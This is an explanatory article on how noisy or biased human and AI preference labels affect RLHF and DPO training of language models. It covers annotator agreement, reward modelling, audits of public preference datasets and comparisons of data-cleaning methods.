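# How flawed preference data misleads the alignment of language models

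## How preference data is collected and what training does with it

A large language model first learns to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers written by people, and many then train it on comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response the labeller preferred. Training makes the model more likely to give responses like the preferred ones. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback now often comes from another language model.

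Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The method also works. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A training stage that changes behaviour this much will also pass on flaws in the labels. A label may record a slip of attention, one person's taste or a liking for long answers, and the standard training procedure does not distinguish these from sound judgement.

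### One pair, from prompt to label

The choice of prompts can introduce a fault before anyone compares responses. Ouyang and colleagues report that when InstructGPT was asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it accepted the premise and listed theories about what the sock might do for the meditator. They suspect this happened because few of the training prompts contained a false premise, so the model had little to generalise from.

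InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and labellers wrote others. The team removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered out personal information. Over 96% of the data was in English. The customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that OpenAI gave no comparable account of how it chose prompts for GPT-4 and its successors.

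The annotators' skills also limit which prompts are used. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, excludes non-English prompts and prompts containing code because its annotators could not be expected to judge the answers. This is a sensible way to avoid bad labels, but a model trained on the remaining data has to extrapolate when a user asks about code. That is one form of distribution mismatch, a difference between the prompts or responses in the training data and those the model later receives or produces.

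If the sock prompt is selected, it needs at least two responses. For each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues drew between four and nine responses from their own models and had a labeller rank them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but those pairs all come from one person's reading of nine texts. When the team shuffled all such pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model (which learns to score responses from the labels) overfitted in a single pass through the data. A dataset can therefore hold less evidence than its number of pairs suggests.

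Most of those responses came from earlier versions of the model in training. Lambert calls such data on-policy and considers it important because models phrase things differently and labels transfer best between closely related models. He adds that the need for it is not well documented. Many public datasets are not on-policy. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 models. The pool included models of several sizes from the same family, so that the family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. Otherwise, a reward model could learn the stronger models' mannerisms. These would be a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label without making the response better.

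Collecting preference data also requires choosing which two responses to compare. The pipeline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generates several candidate responses, estimates upper and lower bounds on each one's reward, and uses these estimates to select the pair for labelling. This should reduce the number of labels needed, but it also makes the composition of the dataset depend on reward estimates that may be wrong. No selection method helps if every candidate is poor. If both responses accept that people should eat socks, for example, the label can only record which response is less bad.

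Suppose response A says briefly that there is no reason to eat socks, while response B offers three paragraphs of theories. A careful labeller picks A, but a hurried one may pick B because it looks thorough. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, and most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money. The contractors also had to guess what the user wanted, since they had not written the prompt.

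*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that avoided that guesswork by having crowdworkers chat with a model themselves and choose between two replies at each turn. The workers largely followed their own idea of what "helpful" meant, did little fact-checking, and often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In a second part of the dataset, on harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful reply, which steered the conversations in a harmful direction. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others against it.

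An AI judge costs less than human annotators. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written rationale. It was shown all four responses to a prompt together to keep the scores consistent. But a single judge's biases repeat across the whole dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which describes a later Nvidia dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-4 picks the right response only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. GPT-4 is also known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

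### Agreement, and what filtering does to it

Researchers usually judge labels by how often labellers agree. Raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two people choose the same response, was 72.6% among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data and about 73% in the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020). It was only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers.

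These figures need some care. Two people tossing coins would already agree on half the pairs, so chance-corrected measures take that half away. Cohen's kappa is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

With chance agreement at 50%, raw agreement of 73% becomes a kappa of 0.46, and 63% becomes 0.26. On the other hand, 27% disagreement does not mean that 27% of the labels are wrong. If each labeller independently picked the better response with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 84% to produce 73% agreement. (Real labellers are not independent, and some pairs have no better response, so this is only a way of reading the number. Direct attempts to count wrong labels use other methods.)

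Researchers often measure annotator agreement on graded scales with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, so "slightly better" against "better" lowers the score only slightly. Wang and colleagues report an initial kappa of 0.465 for the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed people who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three annotators who agreed most out of up to five per sample. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. In all, they and their vendor discarded about half of the annotations. HelpSteer3-Preference, with similar rules, reports 0.890.

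Some of that rise must come from the filtering itself rather than from better judgement. If five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three will always agree, so keeping the three that agree most produces perfect agreement from random choices. The effect is weaker in the HelpSteer datasets because their scales have more than two steps, but a kappa computed after filtering is still a poor guide to how hard people found the task, and it is not comparable with the 73% above.

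Merging labels helps with random mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, while leaving out the workers with the poorest agreement brought no improvement. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Agreement may have been higher after discussion because one researcher had noticed something the other had missed, or because one gave way.

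Annotator disagreement includes both label noise and real differences of taste or values. Label noise is the difference between a label and the preference it was meant to record. More careful labeling can reduce it, but can't remove real differences. The filter in HelpSteer3-Preference removes pairs on which even the three closest annotators are far apart, on the grounds that either the task was too subjective or annotators had overlooked something. This removes a mistake in the case of the sock prompt, but on a contested moral question it removes evidence that people differ. The choice of filter can decide the result. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

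A majority vote also doesn't protect against an error that most labellers share, and neither does pooling data from many sources. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection merged from more than 40 public sources, in which a small set of pairs verified by people guides a language model that labels many more. This procedure can correct many labelling mistakes, but it will also spread any systematic bias of that model across the pairs it labels.

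### The public datasets

Companies publish little of this material. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data. Researchers who study flawed labels therefore keep using a few public datasets, which differ at every step of the pipeline.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses votes on Reddit comments instead of annotators. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that SHP counts one comment as preferred to another if it received more votes without having been visible for longer. Votes are cheap and plentiful, but a joke can collect them as easily as a useful answer. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues had people rate each response separately, on helpfulness and four other qualities, instead of comparing responses.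 PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links each participant's ratings to a profile of that person.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, in live chat | Anthropic's language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers, choosing one of two |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters, indirectly |
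| UltraFeedback | Taken from six public datasets | Four of 17 language models per prompt | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer | About half by the labelling company Scale AI, the rest from templates | One Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters | About 200 annotators in the United States |
| PRISM | Participants from many countries, in live chat | A range of language models | The same participants |

### From labels to a reward

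The label now has to become something a computer can optimise. In standard RLHF the pairs first train a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single score. The link between scores and choices is an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual form, in which r is the reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

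The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For each pair it minimises

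reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose response A is better than response B, and the reward model already scores A higher by 1. A correct label for A then gives a loss of 0.31, while a wrong label for B gives a loss of 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is also larger for the wrong label, with a magnitude of 0.73 compared with 0.27. A single mislabelled pair can therefore change the reward model more than a single correct one, though correct labels normally have the larger total effect because there are more of them.

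The effect of labelling errors on the fitted scores depends on the kind of error. Suppose 95% of careful labellers would choose A, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9. If a random tenth of the labels are flipped, A gets 86% of them and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.8, but A still leads. Errors that lean one way are worse. If labellers share a liking for long answers, it raises the scores of B and every other long response in the dataset, and collecting more labels from the same people only makes the estimate of the wrong gap more precise.

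The formula also gives the same result for two quite different populations. Labels that split 73 to 27 produce a gap of 1 whether everybody leans mildly towards A, or 73% of people firmly want A and the other 27% firmly want B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the theory, cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot recover the separate groups, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. The survey adds that real preferences are sometimes circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no assignment of scores can represent.

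### From a reward to a model

The score of the trained reward model is the proxy reward. It stands in for what people wanted, and in experiments researchers compare it with a gold reward, the score of some standard that they treat as the truth. The language model before preference training is the base policy. RLHF then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base policy).

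KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the base policy's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on responses like the base policy's, and its scores become less reliable on responses unlike them.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal model multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the socks example, the reward model might score the long response B higher than A by 1 because hurried labellers liked it. If the base policy gives A and B equal probability, the optimal model produces B 2.7 times as often as A when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the example shows how a modest preference in the labels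 can make the model almost certain to choose one response over the other.

Best-of-N applies the proxy reward without changing the model. The system draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Bai and colleagues used it, most often with 16 draws, for some of the models that their crowdworkers talked to. A larger N means harder optimisation. When N is large, the chosen response is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high, just as the top scorer in an exam has usually had some luck.

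Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that the reward of a response becomes β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the base policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula that last term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the language model:

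DPO loss = −log σ(β × (change in log-probability of chosen − change in log-probability of rejected)),

where each change is measured from the base policy. In its basic form the method works through a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the model during training. This makes it cheap, and it tempts people to reuse public datasets whose responses came from some other model. Rafailov and colleagues saw the mismatch and suggested a partial remedy, which is to fine-tune the base policy on the preferred responses first.

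### Telling a fault in the data from a fault in the objective

When a trained model misbehaves, the labels are only one possible cause. A simple test is to keep the objective fixed, change the data, and see whether the failure changes.

Some published comparisons come close to this. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer and on HelpSteer2, which carry the same five ratings. The resulting reward models scored 66.1% and 88.8% on RewardBench. The data made a large difference, but HelpSteer2 had better responses, more annotators per response and different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a narrower comparison between three subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 10,000 prompts. The responses came from the strongest, middling or weakest models, and GPT-4's scores determined the labels in all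 three subsets. Overall performance hardly differed, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the quality of the responses.

A preference for length that comes from the labels is a fault in the data. Training with the same loss on pairs in which long and short responses of equal quality win equally often would remove the reason to favour length. The correlation between rated verbosity and rated helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer but 0.06 in HelpSteer2. A different objective might also help, though it would be treating a problem that began in the labels. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model that has to predict verbosity as a separate score can keep it apart from quality.

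DPO can lower the probability of the responses that people preferred, mainly because of its objective. The loss depends only on the difference between the change in the chosen response's log-probability and the change in the rejected one's. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 5, the difference is 3 in favour of the chosen response, so the loss goes down even though the model has become less likely to produce either. This can happen even with perfect labels. Raheja and Pochhi blame the limits of a fixed dataset, and they may be right that fresh responses from the model would make the problem rarer, but it could still happen with the same loss.

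Both the training objective and the dataset contribute to over-optimisation, which means optimising so hard that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. On the objective's side, a low β, a long training run or a large N makes the optimisation stronger. The size and noise of the dataset determine how far the reward model can be optimised against before the gold reward falls, and experiments with simulated annotators have measured this trade-off. Bai and colleagues checked for over-optimisation with real labels. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one while also scoring it with the other. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. This check catches errors that differ between the halves, but it would miss a bias they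 share, such as labellers in both halves preferring long answers.

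## Audits of published datasets

Having people relabel a whole dataset would cost about as much as collecting it, so researchers have tried to use trained models to estimate the share of wrong labels. One method trains a classifier on the dataset's own labels and flags the labels that the classifier finds improbable. The other checks whether a reward model trained by someone else gives the chosen response the higher score. Both methods count labels that disagree with a model, but estimating the number of errors from that count is harder. For the one dataset audited both ways, the results differ by a factor of three to five.

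### Labels that a classifier finds improbable

Cleanlab is an open-source library that looks for mislabelled examples in classification datasets of any kind. It uses a classifier's predicted probabilities for examples the classifier was not trained on. Suppose people have labelled responses "good" or "bad", and those labelled "good" have an average predicted probability of 0.7 of being good. If a response labelled "bad" has a predicted probability of 0.8 of being good, Cleanlab counts the label as a probable error, because the response's probability is higher than the average for responses labelled "good".

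Using a classifier to find mislabeled examples works well when most labels are right and the mistakes are scattered. The classifier then learns the pattern from the correct labels, and the mistakes stand out. But if nothing in the text predicts the label, the classifier's probabilities stay near 50% and it disagrees with about half of all labels. When disagreement is that high, the labels may be nearly random, or the classifier may have lacked the information it needed to predict them.

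In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with ratings of the severity of harm in responses.

| Dataset | What the original label records | Samples | Flagged by Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in one response, 0 to 3 | 118,251 | 1.44% |
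| HelpSteer | Helpfulness of one response, 0 to 4 | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's overall score for one response, 1 to 10 | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Which of two responses a crowdworker chose | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments did better in the votes | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that noise is pervasive whether people or language models did the labelling, and describe the worst cases as severe corruption. The type of label, shown in the second column, is another possible explanation. Each response has its own rating in the three datasets with low figures, while the labels in the two with high figures only record which of two texts did better.

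This matters because Pan and colleagues' models process one response at a time. For the three rated datasets, the team used the rating in the table to split the responses into two classes, above the median and not above it. (This follows the appendix; the main text gives the mean as the cutoff.) HH-RLHF and SHP have no such ratings, and the team doesn't explain how it converted them. Most likely, it labeled every chosen response good and every rejected response bad. The sample count for HH-RLHF fits this reading, since 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the training set that Anthropic released.

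Converting comparisons in this way makes correct labels look wrong. Suppose that every pair in a dataset has the right label, and that the quality of each response is a random number between 0 and 1. A response of quality 0.6 then wins 60% of its comparisons and loses 40%. A classifier that measures quality perfectly and predicts a win for every response above 0.5 would contradict a quarter of these correct labels. Cleanlab sets a stricter threshold and would flag fewer. On the other hand, the two responses in a real pair answer the same prompt and often come from the same model, so they resemble each other more than two random responses do. This makes it harder to tell from one of them alone whether it won.

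A Reddit comment can also count as good in one pair and bad in another. For example, a comment with 50 votes beats one with 20 but loses to one with 200. If the dataset contains both pairs, no classifier can label that comment correctly both times, so accuracy could be near 50% even if votes measured quality perfectly.

Anthropic found that its researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers on about 37% of comparisons. If both groups are equally accurate and independent, each is wrong only about a quarter of the time, so this finding does not confirm Cleanlab's figure of 38.97% for HH-RLHF. A quarter is still a lot of wrong labels, and the human figures are reason enough to be wary of HH-RLHF, with little added by the Cleanlab figure.

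The low figures also miss some errors. If GPT-4 gives one response a 9 and another an 8 when the second is actually better, both scores are probably above the median, so the conversion labels both responses good and hides the mistake in their order. The 6.09% for UltraFeedback therefore estimates how often a response ends up on the wrong side of the median, which is a cruder measure than how often the worse of two responses is scored higher.

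### Chosen responses with the lower score

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined how the two responses in each pair were ranked in five datasets that developers use for DPO. The largest, TuluDPO, has 272,898 pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback. ORPO, which shares its name with a training method, has 44,218 pairs selected from other collections. Code-Preference-Pairs matches each working program with a copy that has deliberately inserted bugs. The other two are UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Djuhera and colleagues describe their paper as the first systematic analysis of open DPO datasets, although Shen and colleagues had compared preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content in 2024.

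A public reward model called FsfairX scored both responses in each pair. The chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Agreement was higher on the code pairs, where one program has a known bug. This result is encouraging for the method, but the working programs also come with explanatory comments, which may have raised their scores.

The reward model is not fully independent of the data, because its developers trained it on a mixture that included UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and SHP. If this affected the UltraFeedback result, it probably raised the agreement, since the model had already fitted labels from that dataset. Djuhera and colleagues also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, from the Skywork series. The score gaps between chosen and rejected responses were distributed similarly, but with more extreme values in both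 directions.

How many wrong labels does 70–80% agreement imply? Let a be the share of pairs on which the reward model gives the better response the higher score, and b the share on which the label is right. If their mistakes are independent,

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels and is right on every pair, 25% of the labels are wrong. If it is right on 90% of pairs, 19% of the labels are wrong, and if it is right on 80%, 8% are wrong. If it is right on only 75%, every label could be correct.

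Nobody has measured *a* for these pairs. Djuhera and colleagues support their reading by noting that people agreed with UltraFeedback's labels only 59–68% of the time, and that the reward model built by UltraFeedback's creators was only 66–71% accurate. Those numbers suggest that the labels are noisy, but also that the pairs are hard for any judge, probably including FsfairX.

Near-ties make the count even harder to interpret. Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset contain two equally good responses, and the label and the reward model agree on all the others. On the ties, they will agree about half the time by chance. Overall agreement is then about 75%, even though every disagreement is on a pair where neither response is better. HelpSteer2 may be partly like this, because most of its reward gaps are close to zero.

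### Labels made in processing

Some doubtful labels come from converting ratings into pairs rather than from a judge. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in a pair the same score. According to Djuhera and colleagues, the choice between the two can then be arbitrary. DPO treats the resulting label exactly as if it recorded a real preference.

HelpSteer2 has human ratings for five qualities, including complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues built their pairs from mean scores. If the mean covers all five qualities, a response can win a pair by being longer, even if the annotators found it no more helpful. Djuhera and colleagues call the use of mean scores simplistic and attribute part of the low agreement for HelpSteer2 to it. Pairs built from the helpfulness rating alone might produce a different level of agreement.

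Faults like these carry over into later datasets. TuluDPO includes pairs from several earlier mixtures without information about each pair, so users can't easily tell which labels began as ties. It also overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so training on both gives extra weight to the shared prompts and any bad labels attached to them.

### Comparing the two audits

The audits have only one dataset in common, UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues used the original HelpSteer, while Djuhera and colleagues used its successor under the same short name, so the 3.58% for one and the 20–30% for the other are not estimates of the same thing.

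The UltraFeedback figures, 6.09% of responses and 20–30% of pairs, could both be accurate. Under the independence assumption above, a reward model that is right on about 78% of pairs would agree with 75% of the labels in a dataset where 6% are wrong, and 78% is quite plausible for difficult comparisons. But this calculation treats the 6% as the share of pairs in the wrong order, which Cleanlab didn't measure. Some of the extra disagreement in the pairwise audit probably comes from near-ties, and some may come from real ordering errors that disappeared when Pan and colleagues split the scores at the median.

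In both audits, a flagged label is only a possible error. The obvious check is to have careful readers judge a few hundred randomly drawn flagged pairs, mixed with unflagged ones, without seeing the labels. Neither paper reports such a check.

### Training without the suspect pairs

An indirect test is to remove the flagged pairs and retrain the model. If many of the pairs were mislabeled, the new model should be better.

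For each of their five datasets, Djuhera and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO, once on all pairs and once on only those where FsfairX agreed with the label. They averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code. The filtered data gave a higher average in all ten comparisons, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The gain from DPO itself wasn't much larger. Training on all of UltraFeedback raised Llama's average by 1.3 points over the model before DPO, and training on the filtered version raised it by 2.8.

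The effect of shrinking a dataset depends on which pairs are removed. On HelpSteer3-Preference, removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with FsfairX's scores raised the reported averages by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7. A large reward gap apparently doesn't make a pair more useful, and a filter that favors clear-cut pairs too strongly can discard useful ones.

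The team also assembled a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five sources. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a task above the lowest level of difficulty, and a higher FsfairX score for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Then they dropped the pairs whose chosen response scored lowest and removed duplicates. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, barely beat TuluDPO on Llama's average score and did worse on instruction following, code and one of the two mathematics benchmarks. So they added back about 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, with some information requests and reasoning problems.

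The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. It raised the benchmark average from 53.96 to 56.04 for Llama and from 59.56 to 62.05 for Qwen. Six other open models gained between 1.1 and 1.9 points. Llama improved most on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where it rose from 56.78 to 63.32. Qwen improved most on the competition problems in MATH, from 43.13 to 49.55.

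It is hard to say how much of this came from removing bad labels. When Djuhera and colleagues left out the reward filter but kept the other steps, the averages fell to 52.86 and 58.79, below those for TuluDPO, which suggests that the filter was needed. But when they used only the reward filter on the pooled datasets, the averages were lower still, at 51.74 and 57.77, although the same filter had improved TuluDPO by itself. Perhaps material from the four weaker datasets lowered the pooled scores, in which case the mix of tasks and sources matters at least as much as the labels.

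The exact size of the gains is also uncertain. The last 3,000 pairs, under 2% of UltraMix, account for about a third of Llama's improvement over TuluDPO. Either those pairs were remarkably useful or the scores vary somewhat between training runs. The paper gives no error bars to help decide between these explanations.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies each method to four datasets, trains a model on each cleaned dataset, and compares that model with one trained on the original data. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. A separate gold reward model scored the trained models' responses, and GPT-4o compared them with those of the model trained without cleaning.

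Some of the methods look for wrong labels. One has GPT-4o score both responses and treats the label as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. Another trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and selects the pairs with the smallest average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. This is similar to Cleanlab but keeps the pairs together. A third uses six public reward models and marks a pair as suspect if a majority or all of them, depending on the version, score the rejected response higher. For each method, Yeh and Li tried both removing the suspect pairs and flipping their labels.

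Other methods ignore reward scores. Two of them keep 6,000 prompts based on automatically assigned topic tags, without considering the labels. One favours prompts with many tags, and the other favours a varied set. The rest measure how much easier a response is to predict once the language model has seen the prompt.

The table gives the average gold reward for some of these treatments.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
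|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that a majority of reward models mark as wrong | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels of those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only pairs that all six mark as wrong | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o marks as wrong | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts with varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

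Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, and it was the only one of the 13 methods that beat no cleaning on every one. Cleaning often made results worse. Only three methods raised the average reward on UltraFeedback, and only five did on HelpSteer2. The best method gained only 0.14 on UltraFeedback, compared with 1.29 on HH-RLHF and 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The large gain on PKU-SafeRLHF fits poorly with Cleanlab's estimate that it was the cleanest of Pan and colleagues' five datasets. One possible explanation is that the dataset's severity ratings are reliable but its pairwise preferences are less so.

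Flipping the labels of flagged pairs was usually worse than removing the pairs. Five of the methods come in both versions, which gives 20 comparisons over the four datasets, and removal had the higher average reward in 16 of them. If 80% of the flagged labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave 20% wrong, but if 30% were wrong, flipping would leave 70% wrong. The poor results for flipping suggest that many flagged labels were not simple reversals. They may have been correct, or the two responses may have been about equally good.

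The results for the tag-based methods suggest that better labels do not explain every improvement. On HH-RLHF, keeping 6,000 prompts with varied tags achieved more than half of the gain from majority voting, although selecting for varied tags does not involve looking for mistakes. In GPT-4o's comparisons, keeping the prompts with the most tags did best on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, while majority voting did best only on HelpSteer2. The other measure came from a reward model, so it may have favoured data that reward models had cleaned.

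On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models mark as wrong cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the pairs that a majority marks as wrong raised it to 8.48. This is strange because the majority set includes every unanimous pair, so the first filter is a milder version of the second. It is hard to think of a property of the labels that would explain this. One or more of the training runs may have gone badly, in which case smaller differences in the table also deserve some doubt.

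### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, a method that leaves out suspect labels during training. It compares each label with the scores the reward model currently gives to responses of similar meaning, and trains only on the share of the data that fits best. To test it, they flipped 20% of the training labels in the three datasets that Cleanlab had rated as clean, and measured the errors on unaltered test labels. The mean squared error was 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training, and 0.063 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.083. The improvement on UltraFeedback was smaller. The best share of data to keep was close to the share they had not flipped.

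Methods of this kind can find scattered mistakes when they exist. Pan and colleagues didn't test their method on HH-RLHF or SHP, where the audit had reported the most noise. They also warn that it relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones, and that it could fail on systematic mistakes.

The same limitation applies to both audits. Suppose most labellers in a dataset were in a hurry and, for the question about eating socks, chose the long answer full of theories. A classifier trained on their labels will learn that long answers tend to be good, and a public reward model may well have learned the same from similar data. When one careful labeller picks the short answer, her label will look improbable, and a filter that removes improbable labels will remove it and keep the others.

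## Studies of annotators' disagreement and consistency

Comparing labels with a model's scores reveals little about why two people label the same pair differently. To study that, researchers need each person's label, but dataset makers often merge the labels into one before release. Researchers who have obtained the separate labels have measured how often people disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers.

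### How often two people agree

The table gives agreement rates for the main datasets. It also includes MultiPref, which has about 10,000 preference pairs and four annotators per pair. Annotators could pick a response or declare a tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the last two rates in *Diverging Preferences*.

| Data | Whose judgements, on what task | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
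| *Learning to summarize* | Two labellers choosing between summaries | Raw | about 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two labellers comparing responses | Raw | 72.6% |
| HH-RLHF | A researcher and a crowdworker choosing between replies | Raw | about 63% |
| UltraFeedback | A person and GPT-4 comparing responses | Raw | 59–68% |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators rating the helpfulness of one response, before filtering | Weighted kappa (corrected for chance) | 0.465 |
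| HelpSteer2 | Annotators' preferences between two responses, worked out from their ratings | Weighted kappa (corrected for chance) | 0.389 |
| MultiPref | Annotators comparing two responses | Weighted kappa (corrected for chance) | 0.268 |

The raw rates can't be compared directly with the weighted kappas, which correct for chance and give partial credit for near misses. In HelpSteer2, agreement is lower on preferences than on single ratings, probably because subtracting one rating from another combines the errors in both and cancels out any quality the two responses share.

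InstructGPT's agreement rate is partly a result of how OpenAI chose its annotators. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off. People selected for agreeing with the same researchers will tend to agree with each other, so unselected workers would probably have agreed less often.

### Why people disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for MultiPref and for about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including those that Nvidia had left out of the public release because annotators disagreed too much. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, so the team treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as a significant preference. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. This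 was true of 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

Random error alone could produce shares of this size. If four labellers each independently pick the better response 84% of the time, they will split on 50% of pairs. A split becomes more likely as more people label a pair, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence against random error by reading diverging pairs. They drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 such pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each. The frequencies add up to more than 100% because one pair could have several causes.

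| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | Advice on choosing a gold or silver necklace, in 356 words or in 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Two regional hot pots compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
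| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to suggest acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining to evaluate a garbled sum, or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
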